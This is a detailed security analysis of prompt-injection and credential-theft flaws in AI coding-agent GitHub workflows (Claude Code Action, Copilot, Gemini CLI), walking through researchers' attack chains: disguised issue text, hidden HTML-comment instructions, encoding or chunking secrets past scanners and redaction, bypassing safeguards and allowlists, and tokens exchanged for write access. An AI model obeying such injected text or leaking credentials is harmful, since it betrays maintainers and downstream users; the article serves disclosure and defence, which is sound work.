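That setting still relies on part of the old assumption. Anthropic's *Security*, as it stood in June 2026, warns that the action doesn't check an allowed bot's repository permissions, and that the bot needn't be installed on the repository. A maintainer can also set the value to `*`, which allows every bot, and may be tempted to do so just to clear an error message. On a public repository whose workflow responds to new issues, that brings back the original flaw.

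### How an identity token becomes write access

A workflow file limits what the workflow token can do, but by default the action uses a different credential, which belongs to the Claude GitHub App. The App can read and write a repository's code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files. Anthropic lists the last two permissions as requested for future features, so the App could change workflow files before the action needed to.

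The action gets the App's token by exchanging an identity token for it. If a workflow allows a job to request identity tokens, the runner gives the job a web address and a credential for using it, in two environment variables. The action uses these to get a signed identity token from GitHub, then sends that token to Anthropic's server. The server verifies it and returns an App token for the repository.

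Anthropic's server can verify that GitHub signed the token and identify the workflow and repository it describes, but it cannot verify that the action sent the request. Anyone who copies the two variables while they remain valid can make both requests from another machine and receive the same kind of App token.

The default workflow file that Anthropic's setup creates grants read access to code, issues and pull requests, plus permission to request identity tokens. Through Anthropic's server, the workflow can use that permission to get an App token with write access to the same code, issues and pull requests. A maintainer checking the file for dangerous permissions would see "read" next to the code and probably miss this. The App token is short-lived and works on only one repository, which limits the damage, but an attacker could still push a commit in seconds.

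To show that a stranger could obtain the two variables, RyotaK wrote an issue that resembled an error message. Claude tried to recover from the apparent error by running commands in the issue, read its own process's environment, and wrote the contents back into the issue with a tool the workflow had approved. The attack required both the model and the harness to fail. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code blocks simple attempts to read the environment file, but RyotaK got around the block.

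RyotaK illustrates the attack with the triage workflow from Claude Code's own repository. A fuller excerpt later in the article shows that this workflow already let any user start the agent, so an attacker wouldn't have needed the App trick there. The trick mattered for agent-mode workflows whose maintainers had left the write-access rule in force.

RyotaK found a similar agent-mode workflow in the action's own repository. An attacker who gained write access there could have altered code that thousands of other projects run, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. RyotaK writes that every repository using the action would have been compromised, which seems slightly too strong. Projects that refer to the action as `v1` run whichever release currently has that name, but those that specify an exact commit would have kept the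 old code until someone updated it. The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used this route against a live target. RyotaK tested it only in repositories set up for the purpose.

### An example workflow that admits everyone

An issue triage agent has to respond to strangers, but the write-access rule blocks them. Anthropic provides a setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, that exempts named users from the rule, or everyone if the value is `*`. Anthropic's official example of a triage workflow used `*`, with a comment saying this was required to triage issues opened by people without write access. Many repositories copied the example, though RyotaK doesn't give a number.

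Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and restricted it to workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as a labelling job that can write only to issues. Anthropic also made the setting work only when the workflow supplies its own token, so that a run started by a stranger would not use the powerful App token. The example followed this advice by granting read access to the code and write access to issues, and by passing in the ordinary workflow token.

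RyotaK objects that even this much is too generous. Write access to issues allows editing or deleting other people's issues. The job also holds the project's Anthropic API key, and a manipulated agent could publish what it found in the public run summary.

In these objections, unlike the complaint about Apps, the maintainer had deliberately let strangers start the agent, so nobody mistook a stranger for a maintainer. The mistake was in the label "limited". It accurately described the workflow token, which could change only issues, but whether changing issues is harmless depends on what else in the repository relies on them, which the triage workflow's file doesn't show.

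### A trusted author and an altered text

The default tag-mode workflow did rely on issues. When a maintainer opens an issue that mentions `@claude`, GitHub sends a message describing the event, and the action checks that the maintainer has write access. It then fetches the issue's current text from GitHub to build the prompt. If someone edits the issue between the event and this fetch, Claude receives the new text as though the maintainer had written it.

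This is a time-of-check error. The action checked who had opened the issue, but the harness fetched the text afterwards and treated it as still that person's. Repeating the permission check just before the fetch would not have helped, because the maintainer's permission never changed. The action needed to verify that the text was still the same.

Anthropic already knew about this kind of problem. Each piece of text that *Claude Code Action* fetched was a separate handoff, and Anthropic had been fixing them one field at a time. The action's change history records a filter that excludes comments and reviews edited after the trigger. For titles, Anthropic used the title in GitHub's original message instead of fetching it again, and added a test for this sort of race. The issue body, which usually contains most of the instructions, remained exposed.

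### The authorities gained along the way

An outsider can't normally edit a maintainer's issue, but the triage workflow's token could. RyotaK describes how an attacker could use one workflow to reach the other. The table lists what the attacker would hold at each stage.

| Authority | Where it comes from | What the project had assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Open an issue | Any GitHub account | Opening an issue can't change code |
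| Start the triage agent | The `*` setting | The job's permissions are too small to matter |
| Edit other people's issues | A workflow token leaked through the public summary | No job with more power trusts an issue's text |
| Supply text to a run that a maintainer started | An edit made before the action fetches the issue | The text still belongs to its author |
| Change code and workflow files | Identity-token variables exchanged for an App token | Whoever presents the identity token is the action |

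With the App trick, an attacker could skip the middle of this sequence in any vulnerable agent-mode workflow that could request identity tokens.

The longer route depends on timing more than RyotaK's account suggests. In that account, the attacker obtains the workflow token and then waits for a trusted user to call Claude. But a workflow token expires when its job ends, and the triage step in Claude Code's repository had a five-minute limit. The attacker would need a live token when a maintainer mentioned Claude, and would then have to make the edit before the action fetched the issue. That could well happen on a busy repository, but the attacker might wait a long time on a quiet one.

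### Fixes from January to April

RyotaK reported the example workflow and related problems on 17 January, the day after the App was fixed, according to the article. On 17 February, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in the repository of Cline, another coding agent. On 24 February, *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) added a workflow to Anthropic's repository that posts a comment requesting a security review whenever a pull request adds or changes `allowed_non_write_users`. This may stop Anthropic's developers from repeating the mistake, but it does not protect projects that had already copied the example.

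Anthropic also stopped publishing the run summary by default, which closed one route for leaking secrets, but RyotaK soon found others. The issue-viewing command in `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, accepts a web address in place of an issue number. A manipulated agent could therefore use an apparently read-only command to send a secret to an attacker's server by including it in the address. Anthropic responded with a wrapper script that runs `gh` for the agent and accepts exactly one argument, which must contain only digits.

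A rule that describes the one acceptable form of input is much harder to evade than a list of suspicious forms. But the wrapper protects only workflows that use it. In June 2026, Anthropic's example of a restricted tool list for workflows open to outsiders still approved `gh issue view` with any arguments. A maintainer who copies that example gets the unwrapped command and relies on some other check in Claude Code to refuse the address.

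In version 1.0.77, released in March, Anthropic began removing several kinds of credentials from the processes that Claude Code starts, including those for requesting identity tokens. The removal is automatic only in workflows that set `allowed_non_write_users`. The longer attack takes its identity credentials from the default tag-mode workflow, which has no reason to set that option. The workflow token stays available either way, because scripts need it to call GitHub. Anthropic therefore tells maintainers never to substitute a personal access token, because it stays the same between runs and an attacker could recover it a piece at a time.

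According to RyotaK, Anthropic had fixed the reported flaws by version 1.0.94, after several more rounds of fixes and bypasses. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 under CVSS version 4 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for the bypasses. RyotaK published the findings on 1 June and argued that researchers have too little incentive to look for flaws of this kind. RyotaK lives partly on bounties and so has a financial interest in that argument, but $4,800 does look small compared with the value of write access to code that other companies run in their build pipelines.

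RyotaK still advises against `allowed_non_write_users`, even in a workflow with no obvious way to send data out, and cites about 50 other reported bypasses of Claude Code's permission system. The Hacker News advises only that such a workflow hold no secrets except the API key and the workflow token. This is easier to follow, since the agent can't run without the key, but a stranger might still be able to get the key.

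### A cutoff that could move

Anthropic made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. This fix depends on knowing when the trigger happened. In August, CodeAnt AI reported that version 1.0.185 could get that time wrong when a maintainer started a run by adding a label.

The action searched the issue's history for the most recent event of anyone adding a label of that name. GitHub's triage role lets a collaborator comment and manage labels but not change code. They couldn't start a run with write access, but could add the same label again while the maintainer's run was still preparing its prompt. The action would then mistake the newer event for its own trigger, so a comment written after the maintainer's approval would appear to predate it and would go into the prompt.

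CodeAnt AI tested this with a local repository and made-up credentials. The maintainer asked Claude to copy an approval value from the supplied context into a file, then commit and push the file. The collaborator's comment contained a value and no instructions. When the newer label event was present, Claude copied the collaborator's value and pushed the file. When the later event involved a different label, the comment stayed out of the prompt. Each case gave the same result in all three runs.

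Claude was doing what the maintainer had asked, so a model that resisted prompt injection perfectly would have pushed the same file. The task made the flaw easy to see, though, and a project whose tasks take nothing from comments would be at less risk. Anthropic accepted the report on 13 August and rated the flaw 7.5. CodeAnt AI knew of no confirmed fix by 24 August. It recommended that the action identify the exact event that was authorised instead of searching for one that resembles it.

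## Secrets hidden from one tool and readable by another: Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

In March 2026, Anthropic began removing credentials from the processes that Claude Code starts in workflows open to untrusted users. In June, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a way to still read those credentials through a tool that does not start a process.

In the release notes for the March change, *claude-code-action v1.0.77*, Anthropic describes an attack in which a malicious issue gets Claude to run a shell command that reads the API key from the shell's environment. Anthropic wrote that taking the key out of that environment "removes the read primitive entirely". That was true of the shell, but the model could also call Read, Claude Code's file-reading tool, which is a function inside the harness itself.

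### Two routes to an environment

According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, the setting removes credentials from the environments of shell commands, hooks and the MCP servers that Claude Code starts on the same machine, but the main process keeps them. On Linux, the setting also runs shell commands in a separate process namespace, where only their own processes are visible. A shell command there can't read the key from its own environment or from the harness's.

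Microsoft found that neither measure covered Read.

| | Shell command | Read tool |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In a new process | Inside the harness's main process |
| Isolation | Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox | None |
| Environment it can read as its own | A copy without the API key | The original, with the API key |
| Change in version 2.1.128 | None | Refuses certain system files |

The gap was easy to miss because anyone who tested Claude Code's protection from the shell would have seen it work. On Linux, every process can read its own environment at the same path, and the contents depend on which process opens it. A shell command that reads that path gets the filtered copy, while Read gets the full one. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the harmless half of this in Gemini CLI, where a shell command that reads its own environment gets only the filtered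 copy.

So Anthropic had established that the processes Claude Code started held no API key (*P*). To let strangers' text into the prompt safely, it needed to know that none of the model's tools could read the key (*Q*).

Microsoft's test workflow let users without write access start the agent, which ensured that the scrubbing was on. The hostile text presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to shorten the key before printing it. Claude called Read, got the key and shortened it as instructed. Shortening the key made the model less likely to recognise the output as a credential and refuse, and GitHub's scanner didn't recognise it either.

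An attacker would still need a way to receive the secret, such as a web request, an issue comment or a log with full output switched on. In a public repository, the workflow file is also public, so the attacker can see in advance which of these are available. Microsoft shows a successful run but gives no success rate. Microsoft owns GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Claude Code, but Anthropic's documentation and fix support Microsoft's main claim.

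### An hour inside the sandbox

Microsoft's researchers first built a workflow that gave them an interactive shell on the runner. They then let a frontier AI model explore from there without the source code, but after an hour it had found nothing they could use.

The researchers next gave the model the code of Claude Code Action and the obfuscated development kit that the action calls. They directed the model, checked its findings and tried variations, and this time they found the gap.

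Microsoft doesn't explain why the first attempt failed, and an hour isn't long. A likely reason is that the shell came from Claude Code's own shell tool, so the model was working inside the sandbox, where the environment held no key and the model couldn't see the harness's process. Nothing there would have revealed that Read ran outside the sandbox, but the source code would have. Testing from inside a sandbox can show that the sandbox works, but it reveals little about tools that run outside it.

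Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.128 on 5 May. The Read tool can no longer open several files in `/proc`, the directory where Linux presents information about running processes. The key stays in the main process.

The shell's protection also has a gap on some runners. The action has to install Bubblewrap first, and Anthropic calls this installation "best-effort" in the code for that step. The action skips it on systems other than Linux and on machines without the necessary installer, which can include self-hosted runners, and the job continues if the installation fails. Claude Code still trims the shell's environment on such a machine, but without the separate namespace, a shell command could normally read the harness's environment instead. Anthropic tells maintainers that the scrubbing reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't eliminate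 it.

### Copilot's three filters

Two weeks before Microsoft's report, Aonan Guan, a security engineer at Wyze Labs, described a similar gap in GitHub's Copilot agent in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). The title plays on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct machines they have taken over. In this attack the channel is GitHub, where the attacker's text comes in through an issue or pull request and the stolen credentials leave in a comment or commit. Guan found the pattern in an Anthropic product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test it on agents from Google and GitHub.

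The Copilot agent starts work when someone assigns it an issue, and proposes its changes in a pull request. GitHub had added three protections. The harness removed sensitive variables from the shell's environment and, before each push, sent the changes to GitHub's secret scanner. A firewall limited outgoing connections to approved hosts.

Guan bypassed all of these defenses in one attack. The main process and the process running an MCP server had kept their full environments, and the shell could read both. Copilot collected the environments of the running processes and saved them in encoded form. The scanner missed the GitHub tokens because it looks for their characteristic prefixes, which the encoding had changed. The firewall allowed the commit because the agent has to send its work to GitHub. Guan then downloaded a 158-kilobyte file from the pull request and decoded it, recovering four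 credentials from the MCP server's process.

Each protection worked as intended. The shell's environment lacked the listed variables, the changes contained no recognisable token, and the destination was an approved host. Even together, these conditions did not rule out a secret being leaked.

The attack also needed somebody to assign the issue to Copilot. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, so that person saw only a harmless request. Anthropic says its own action strips HTML comments and several other kinds of hidden text before building the prompt.

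GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with the filter's code, recovered from Copilot's compressed program file, and the list of variables the filter removed. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but called the exposure a known consequence of the current design and said it was exploring ways to restrict it. The filter is good evidence for Guan's side, because GitHub would hardly have written it unless it wanted to keep those variables from the shell.

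### A reviewer with every variable

Guan had started with Claude Code Security Review, a separate Anthropic action that looks for security flaws in pull requests. It had no such filter. It put the pull request's title straight into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools and let the processes it started inherit every environment variable. Guan wrote instructions into a title, and Claude posted the credentials it obtained as a "security finding". This was ordinary prompt injection without a trust handoff, because nothing had checked the title or hidden the variables.

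GitHub normally withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, so an outsider could steal secrets only from a repository that had chosen to expose them to those pull requests. Guan says such repositories exist but doesn't say how many.

Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan submitted the flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It also barred the action from running `ps`, a program that lists processes and can print their environments. Anthropic now says in *Claude Code Security Review* that the action isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. This restriction is awkward for a security reviewer because untrusted pull requests most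 need review.

Google's Gemini CLI action kept its API key out of the shell's environment but left it in the parent process, according to *GitInject* (2026). Guan's team got Gemini to post the key in a public comment, and Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding warnings to the system prompt without changing the agent's tools (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

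None of the three vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory. securityv0's *The Incident* (2026) attributes this to the vendors handling the reports as product bugs through their bounty programmes. That explanation fits the vendors' positions, since a CVE record usually identifies affected versions, and a company that considers a weakness inherent in the design may have no fixed version to offer. This reasoning applies less to Anthropic, which had rated the flaw critical and changed the code.

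Guan told Lyons that some projects still specify a vulnerable version and may never learn of the problem. An advisory could have reached them. Copilot's users have no version to update because the agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, but they had reason to want a warning too, since Guan advises them to check issues previously assigned to Copilot for hidden comments.

### Banning `ps` or leaving it nothing to find

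Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review forbids `ps`, while Claude Code's scrubbing mode lets the shell run it inside the separate namespace, where `ps` can't list the harness process.

Banning `ps` isn't enough because, as Guan points out, a command that prints files can get the same information. SecurityWeek notes that Guan didn't attempt a full bypass after the ban, so nobody has demonstrated this against the patched action. It would probably work, though, since Fendley and colleagues took Gemini's key from the parent process using only commands on the workflow's allowlist. A separate namespace would protect the information whichever program the attacker used.

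Suppose copies of a secret exist in *k* places and the model can use *t* tools. The secret is safe only if none of the *t* × *k* combinations of tool and place lets the model read it. With five tools and three copies, there are 15 combinations. Banning a tool eliminates at most three of them, while removing a copy eliminates five. A new tool can add three more, even if its author doesn't know the secret exists.

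Copies of a secret are also easy to overlook. GitHub's standard checkout step can save the workflow token in git's configuration file, inside the workspace, and scrubbing the environment doesn't remove it from there. *GitInject* describes an attack that stole the token from that file in a Codex review workflow. An option in the checkout step prevents this copy, but it doesn't protect credentials stored elsewhere.

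Anthropic's fix to Read is better than the ban on `ps` because Read takes a file path, which the harness can check far more reliably than a shell command. But any other tool that opens files from inside the main process would need the same restriction. Microsoft also doesn't say how Read recognises the forbidden files, which matters because Meged got past an earlier check on shell commands by writing the path to such a file in another form.

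Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running Claude Code, describes using a sandbox to limit what shell commands can read and permission rules to restrict the agent's own tools. A wrapper removes inherited credentials before launching Claude Code, so even the main process starts without them.

An agent can use a credential that a separate program holds for it. In cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic, the sandbox gets a limited credential, which a proxy exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. Reading every file and variable in the sandbox would not reveal the real token. A manipulated agent could still send harmful requests through the proxy, so limiting those requests matters as much as hiding the token. Microsoft recommends Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", under which a single workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets and the power to act or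 communicate externally.

### From a stolen credential to running code

Microsoft's attack read a secret without running any of the attacker's code. Guan's attacks on Claude and Copilot ran commands, but only on the runner. Whether an attacker can then run code elsewhere depends on the stolen credential.

A thief with an Anthropic API key can make model calls at the owner's expense, but can't use the key to change the repository. A workflow token can change code only if the workflow gave it write access to the code. Anthropic's example workflow for Claude Code Security Review grants read access to code and write access to pull requests, so a token stolen there could not alter the source. A package publishing token is much more dangerous because a thief can use it to release an altered version of the package that runs on users' machines, possibly long after the job has finished.

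The credentials for requesting identity tokens are the most likely link between Microsoft's finding and code execution. Microsoft demonstrated the theft of an API key and said that Read might expose other credentials. If a workflow could request identity tokens, the main process might also hold the two variables that RyotaK showed an attacker could exchange for write access to the repository. The attacker could then commit code for the next build to run, though Microsoft didn't test this attack.

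Guan's Copilot demonstration ended with the decoded credentials, which included a workflow token and a variable named as a personal access token. Guan doesn't list their permissions or show anyone using them. To use the workflow token, an attacker would have had to find the pull request, decode the file and act before Copilot's job finished.

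## Gemini CLI: folders trusted automatically and an allowlist that was ignored

On 24 April 2026, Google published an advisory about two flaws in Gemini CLI and in `run-gemini-cli`, its package for running the agent in GitHub workflows. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the advisory. The first flaw let files in a repository configure the harness before anyone had decided to trust them, so an attacker could exploit it without persuading the model of anything. The second made the harness ignore an operator's list of permitted commands, which helped an attacker only if the model proposed a harmful command. Google gave the pair a single severity score of 10.0 out of 10 and fixed both in version 0.39.1.

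### Trusted because there was nobody to ask

Google built a folder-trust check into Gemini CLI because a project's settings and `.env` files can make the tool run programs. According to Google, when the check is switched on in an interactive session, the harness scans the folder, warns about settings that would approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox, and asks the user whether to trust the folder. If the user declines, the harness ignores the project's settings and `.env` files and does not connect to any MCP servers.

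In headless mode, Gemini CLI treated every workspace as trusted. The harness had established only that no user was there to answer a prompt (*P*). Loading the workspace's settings was safe only if the files came from someone the project trusted (*Q*), and the absence of a user is no evidence of that. A CI pipeline is arguably more likely than a programmer's own machine to hold a stranger's files, because one of its main jobs is to check strangers' changes.

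According to Google's CVE for this flaw, the code execution happened in the container launcher, the part of the harness that starts the sandbox. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) reports that the launcher did not neutralise hostile input in an operating-system command, so a crafted `.env` file could run code on the runner itself. The sandbox could not prevent this because it had not started yet. Kovacs, in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*, notes that the attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model, so it would have worked even if the model refused every hostile instruction.

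The attacker had to get a file into the workspace, which opening an issue doesn't do. The workflows at risk were those that check out a stranger's pull request, for example to review it. GitHub withholds most secrets from ordinary runs on such pull requests, so the worst outcomes required either a workflow whose author had given it credentials anyway or a self-hosted runner that later jobs would reuse.

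Only months earlier, Google had made folders untrusted by default, according to Gemini CLI's release notes for 14 January 2026. In February, the developer galz10 (2026) made the harness treat more runs as headless so that non-interactive commands would skip the trust prompt. The wider definition covered any run with the auto-approve flag and any run that began with a question typed on the command line.

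GitHub's *fix(patch)* (2026), a pull request that copied the change into a preview release, includes a review by Google's AI code reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. The review calls the change "a critical security bypass" and warns that the harness could now run untrusted hooks and load unsanitised environment variables from any directory. Google's developers merged the pull request on 12 February.

The reviewer suggested detecting headless mode only from reliable signs, such as the variable that marks a CI run. That would have helped programmers at their desks, but Gemini CLI would still have trusted every CI workspace automatically. The advisory lists all earlier versions as affected, so the February change seems to have widened an existing rule.

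galz10 had added a filter to Gemini CLI for hostile `.env` files, which let an untrusted folder's file set only authentication keys. The filter didn't apply in headless mode, because that mode had already marked the folder as trusted.

### Approving a call and permitting it

The second flaw was in Gemini CLI's auto-approve mode, which operators turn on with the `--yolo` flag. Operators could also restrict the shell tool to particular commands with an entry such as `run_shell_command(echo)`, which was meant to let the agent only print text in the shell. In auto-approve mode, the harness ignored the part in brackets and ran any shell command the model proposed.

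Auto-approve mode should only remove the need for a person to confirm permitted calls, but it also made the harness ignore the allowlist that defined which calls were permitted. This hardly matters to a programmer who has deliberately let the agent act without restrictions. In a pipeline, however, the operator turns the mode on because nobody is there to approve calls, and relies on the allowlist for safety. Google itself recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that triage issues submitted by strangers.

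The harness ran only what the model proposed, so an attacker first had to get the model to propose a malicious command. But operators write allowlists for cases where an attacker succeeds.

Version 0.39.1 applies the allowlist in auto-approve mode too. Google warned that some workflows "may fail silently" after the update because they relied on commands missing from their allowlists. A maintainer whose triage workflow stopped working would have to decide which of those commands to allow, and the quickest fix is to allow them all.

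The advisory credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security but doesn't specify who found which flaw. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) attributes the folder-trust flaw to Meged and the allowlist flaw to Pillar. Novee's report, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), is consistent with this, since it describes hostile configuration that takes effect before the sandbox starts. So is CVE-2026-12537, which Google published two months after the advisory. It describes only the `.env` route and credits Meged and Devansh Batham. Anyone who tracks vulnerabilities only by CVE will therefore find no entry for the allowlist flaw.

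### What the score of 10.0 counts

The advisory gives the score's components under CVSS version 3.1 as a string of eight terms.

| Term | Rating | Meaning in this case |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector: network | The attacker works over the internet, through a pull request or an issue |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
| PR:N | Privileges required: none | An account with no rights in the repository is enough |
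| UI:N | User interaction: none | Nobody in the project has to do anything |
| S:C | Scope: changed | The damage reaches systems beyond Gemini CLI |
| C:H | Confidentiality impact: high | The attacker can read the secrets within reach |
| I:H | Integrity impact: high | The attacker can alter files and code |
| A:H | Availability impact: high | The attacker can stop the affected systems from working |

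The changed scope lifts the score to the maximum. With an unchanged scope, the other seven terms would give 9.8.

These terms fit the folder-trust flaw better than the allowlist flaw. The attack complexity rating is debatable when the attacker depends on a model that may refuse, though changing it to "high" would only lower the score to 9.0, which is still critical. The user interaction rating is right for a workflow that starts on every new issue, but not for one that a maintainer has to start by hand.

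The CVE also scores 10.0 under version 4 of the scoring system, which rates damage to other systems separately instead of using a single term for scope. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 7.8 under version 3. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537* lists that lower score with a "local" attack vector, low complexity and no required privileges. Those ratings give 7.8 if the scorer also assumed high impacts, an unchanged scope and required user interaction. The lower score would then apply to a programmer running Gemini CLI by hand in a hostile folder, and the 10.0 to a pipeline that fetches the folder automatically.

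Google set the CVE's optional urgency rating to "clear", the lowest level, presumably because the patch was two months old by then. In an assessment attached to the record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation but rated the attack as automatable.

### A token the agent was not given

Lisichkin's allowlist finding began with a case that Pillar named TrustIssues. A scanner from Pillar, which sells tools for securing agents, flagged an issue triage workflow in Google's `draco` repository. Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the agent ran in auto-approve mode with shell access.

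Lisichkin opened an issue whose text got Gemini to copy the environment of its parent process into the public issue. This exposed the Gemini API key and the credentials for requesting identity tokens. Fendley and colleagues had also obtained a Gemini API key from a parent process. Pillar blanked the issue and reported the vulnerability on 16 April, and Google acknowledged the report the same day. According to Lisichkin, the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, and this attempt worked because its text never mentioned secrets.

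The same workflow template ran in Gemini CLI's repository and at least eight other Google repositories. Gemini CLI's was the most valuable target because its code goes out to everyone who installs the agent. As a precaution, its maintainers had set the workflow token variable to an empty value in the step that ran Gemini, with a comment explaining that the step handled untrusted input.

That kept the token out of the agent's environment (*P*), but the job was safe only if the agent could not get the token at all (*Q*). The checkout step earlier in the job had, by default, left the token in git's configuration file, which the agent could read like any source file. The comment in the workflow suggests that whoever wrote it understood the danger but did not know about the second copy.

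Enforcing the allowlist alone would not have stopped Lisichkin's attacks. The commands began with a program that a triage workflow might well permit, such as `echo`, and put a malicious command inside its argument, where the shell would run it first. A check that compared only the start of the full command would have passed them. Lisichkin reports that Google also began refusing such nested commands and redirections, a change that matters as much as enforcing the allowlist.

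### From starting workflows to changing code

The token on disk had read-only access to the repository's code, but it could write to issues and commit statuses. It also had the `actions: write` permission, which lets its holder start the project's other workflows.

One of those workflows, a quick test of the software, had write access to the code and let whoever started it choose which version of the repository to check out. An attacker with the triage token could start the test and point it at a version in their own fork. A modified package file in that version would run during the test and send the attacker the test job's token, which could push changes to the main branch.

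GitHub correctly verified that the triage token was allowed to start workflows. The test workflow also assumed that whoever started it would choose safe code to run. That was reasonable while only maintainers could start it, but not after the triage job received `actions: write`. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because the triage file shows only read access to the code, and nothing in the test file indicates that outsiders could start it.

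The attacker can start the second workflow at will, whereas RyotaK's longer route through Claude Code Action depended on a maintainer happening to call Claude while a stolen token was still valid. The triage token still expires when its job ends, so the injected command kept that job running for another five minutes.

Lisichkin did not try this chain on Google's repository. Pillar copied both workflows into its own organisation, relaxed the system prompt that told Gemini how to label issues, and reproduced every step there, up to pushing code to the main branch. Lisichkin justified relaxing the prompt by saying, correctly, that a system prompt is not a reliable security boundary. However, the test shows only that the permissions allowed an attacker to get from one token to the next, not how often the original prompt would have stopped the attack. The `draco` test partly answers that question,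 because it extracted secrets from a live Google workflow.

The timeline in Lisichkin's article shows that Google disabled the workflow in several repositories on 17 April, a day after the first report, and released the fixed version a week later. The article's summary, however, dates the patch to two days after the report.

### Folder trust as a setting

The change to folder trust could break existing workflows, because a headless run no longer loads a project's settings unless the operator has declared the folder trusted. The advisory tells maintainers to set `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to true if their workflows handle only trusted input, and to harden the workflows before setting the variable if they handle untrusted input.

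Both groups therefore end up with a trusted folder. In an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI also turns off automatic tool approval, and a headless agent can't do much without it. Google's updated example workflows, in GitHub's *Modernize example workflows for trust and security*, all set the variable.

Setting the variable is reasonable for issue triage, since the stranger supplies no files. In a job that checks out a stranger's pull request, it recreates the problem the fix was meant to solve. Action1 writes that the patch also strengthened the container launcher, although the advisory describes only the trust change. Even with a safe launcher, a trusted folder can define hooks and MCP servers. Gemini CLI's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* accordingly favors reviews that a maintainer starts deliberately, and not on forks. The maintainer's decision then replaces the automatic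 label, which helps only if the maintainer checks what the branch contains.

Google's instructions are also inconsistent in places. The advisory and the example workflows use `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, while the trust guidance and the documentation use `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`. The advisory describes pipelines that will fail to load their settings, but the documentation describes an error that stops the run, and only if the operator has enabled folder trust. Google was still adjusting this code in October, when version 0.64.0 corrected how headless mode passes on the trust decision, according to Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes*.

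The new examples also stop the checkout step from saving its token and replace most shell commands with Gemini CLI's own file tools. The old example for scheduled triage let the agent run `printenv`, which prints environment variables, and told it to write its results to a file from which GitHub sets variables for later steps. The new version returns the results as an ordinary output. The trust guidance now warns that `actions: write` can be dangerous even though it looks like a reduced permission.

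The examples also turn the sandbox off explicitly, which leaves the tool allowlist to do most of the work of restraining the agent.

### An allowlist under an old name

In June, Lisichkin found that the allowlist in Gemini CLI's own triage workflow still had no effect. Lisichkin's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (2026) describes how an attacker could have exploited this, starting from a public issue, to take control of a Google Cloud project.

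The new target was another file left behind by an earlier step. The workflow logged in to Google Cloud through Workload Identity Federation, Google's version of the exchange in which a job trades a GitHub identity token for a short-lived access token. The login step saved a plain-text file containing what a program needs to make that exchange. Keeping this file on the runner was fairly safe when only someone already running code there could read it, but a triage agent with a file-reading tool could expose it to someone who wasn't.

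The workflow's allowlist named only a file-reading tool and the shell command `echo`. Lisichkin first tried using just these, which could leak data but were poorly suited to stealing a long secret. In a test copy of the workflow, the injected text told Gemini to read the file and print it to the public log in short pieces, so that GitHub wouldn't redact the secret. One field alone was more than 3,000 characters long, and Gemini printed about 900 before losing track. An attacker would also have had to reassemble the pieces and complete the exchange before the job ended.

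During these tests, an AI system that Lisichkin was using to carry out the attacks got Gemini to run Python, which was not on the allowlist. The log showed that the harness had matched the call to a rule allowing every tool with any arguments.

The allowlist was ignored because the workflow used an old setting name. It listed its tools under `coreTools`, at the top level of the settings, but version 0.46.0 of Gemini CLI read the list only from `tools.core`. The CLI silently discarded the old setting and, with no allowlist, allowed everything in auto-approve mode. The April fix enforced only allowlists that used the new names. Lisichkin, who had helped find the original flaw, had assumed from the advisory that it was fixed.

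This resembles a parser mismatch, but it involves a configuration file instead of a command. The maintainers had written a restriction that the harness ignored. Google had encouraged the mistake in an earlier version of its trust guidance, which put a "strict" allowlist for untrusted data under the old name, `coreTools`. Anyone who copied that example and ran a version that ignored the old name had no allowlist.

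A misnamed trust variable does much less harm, because the harness ignores it and treats the folder as untrusted. Misnaming the allowlist setting removed every limit, yet the workflow went on labelling issues as before. A harness could prevent this by refusing to start in auto-approve mode when it finds no allowlist or an unrecognised setting.

With unrestricted shell access, an attacker could send out the whole credentials file in one step and use it to act as the workflow's service account, a Google Cloud identity for programs. Google's setup script had given that account permission to impersonate every other service account in the project. One of these had the Editor role, which allows changes to most of what a project contains.

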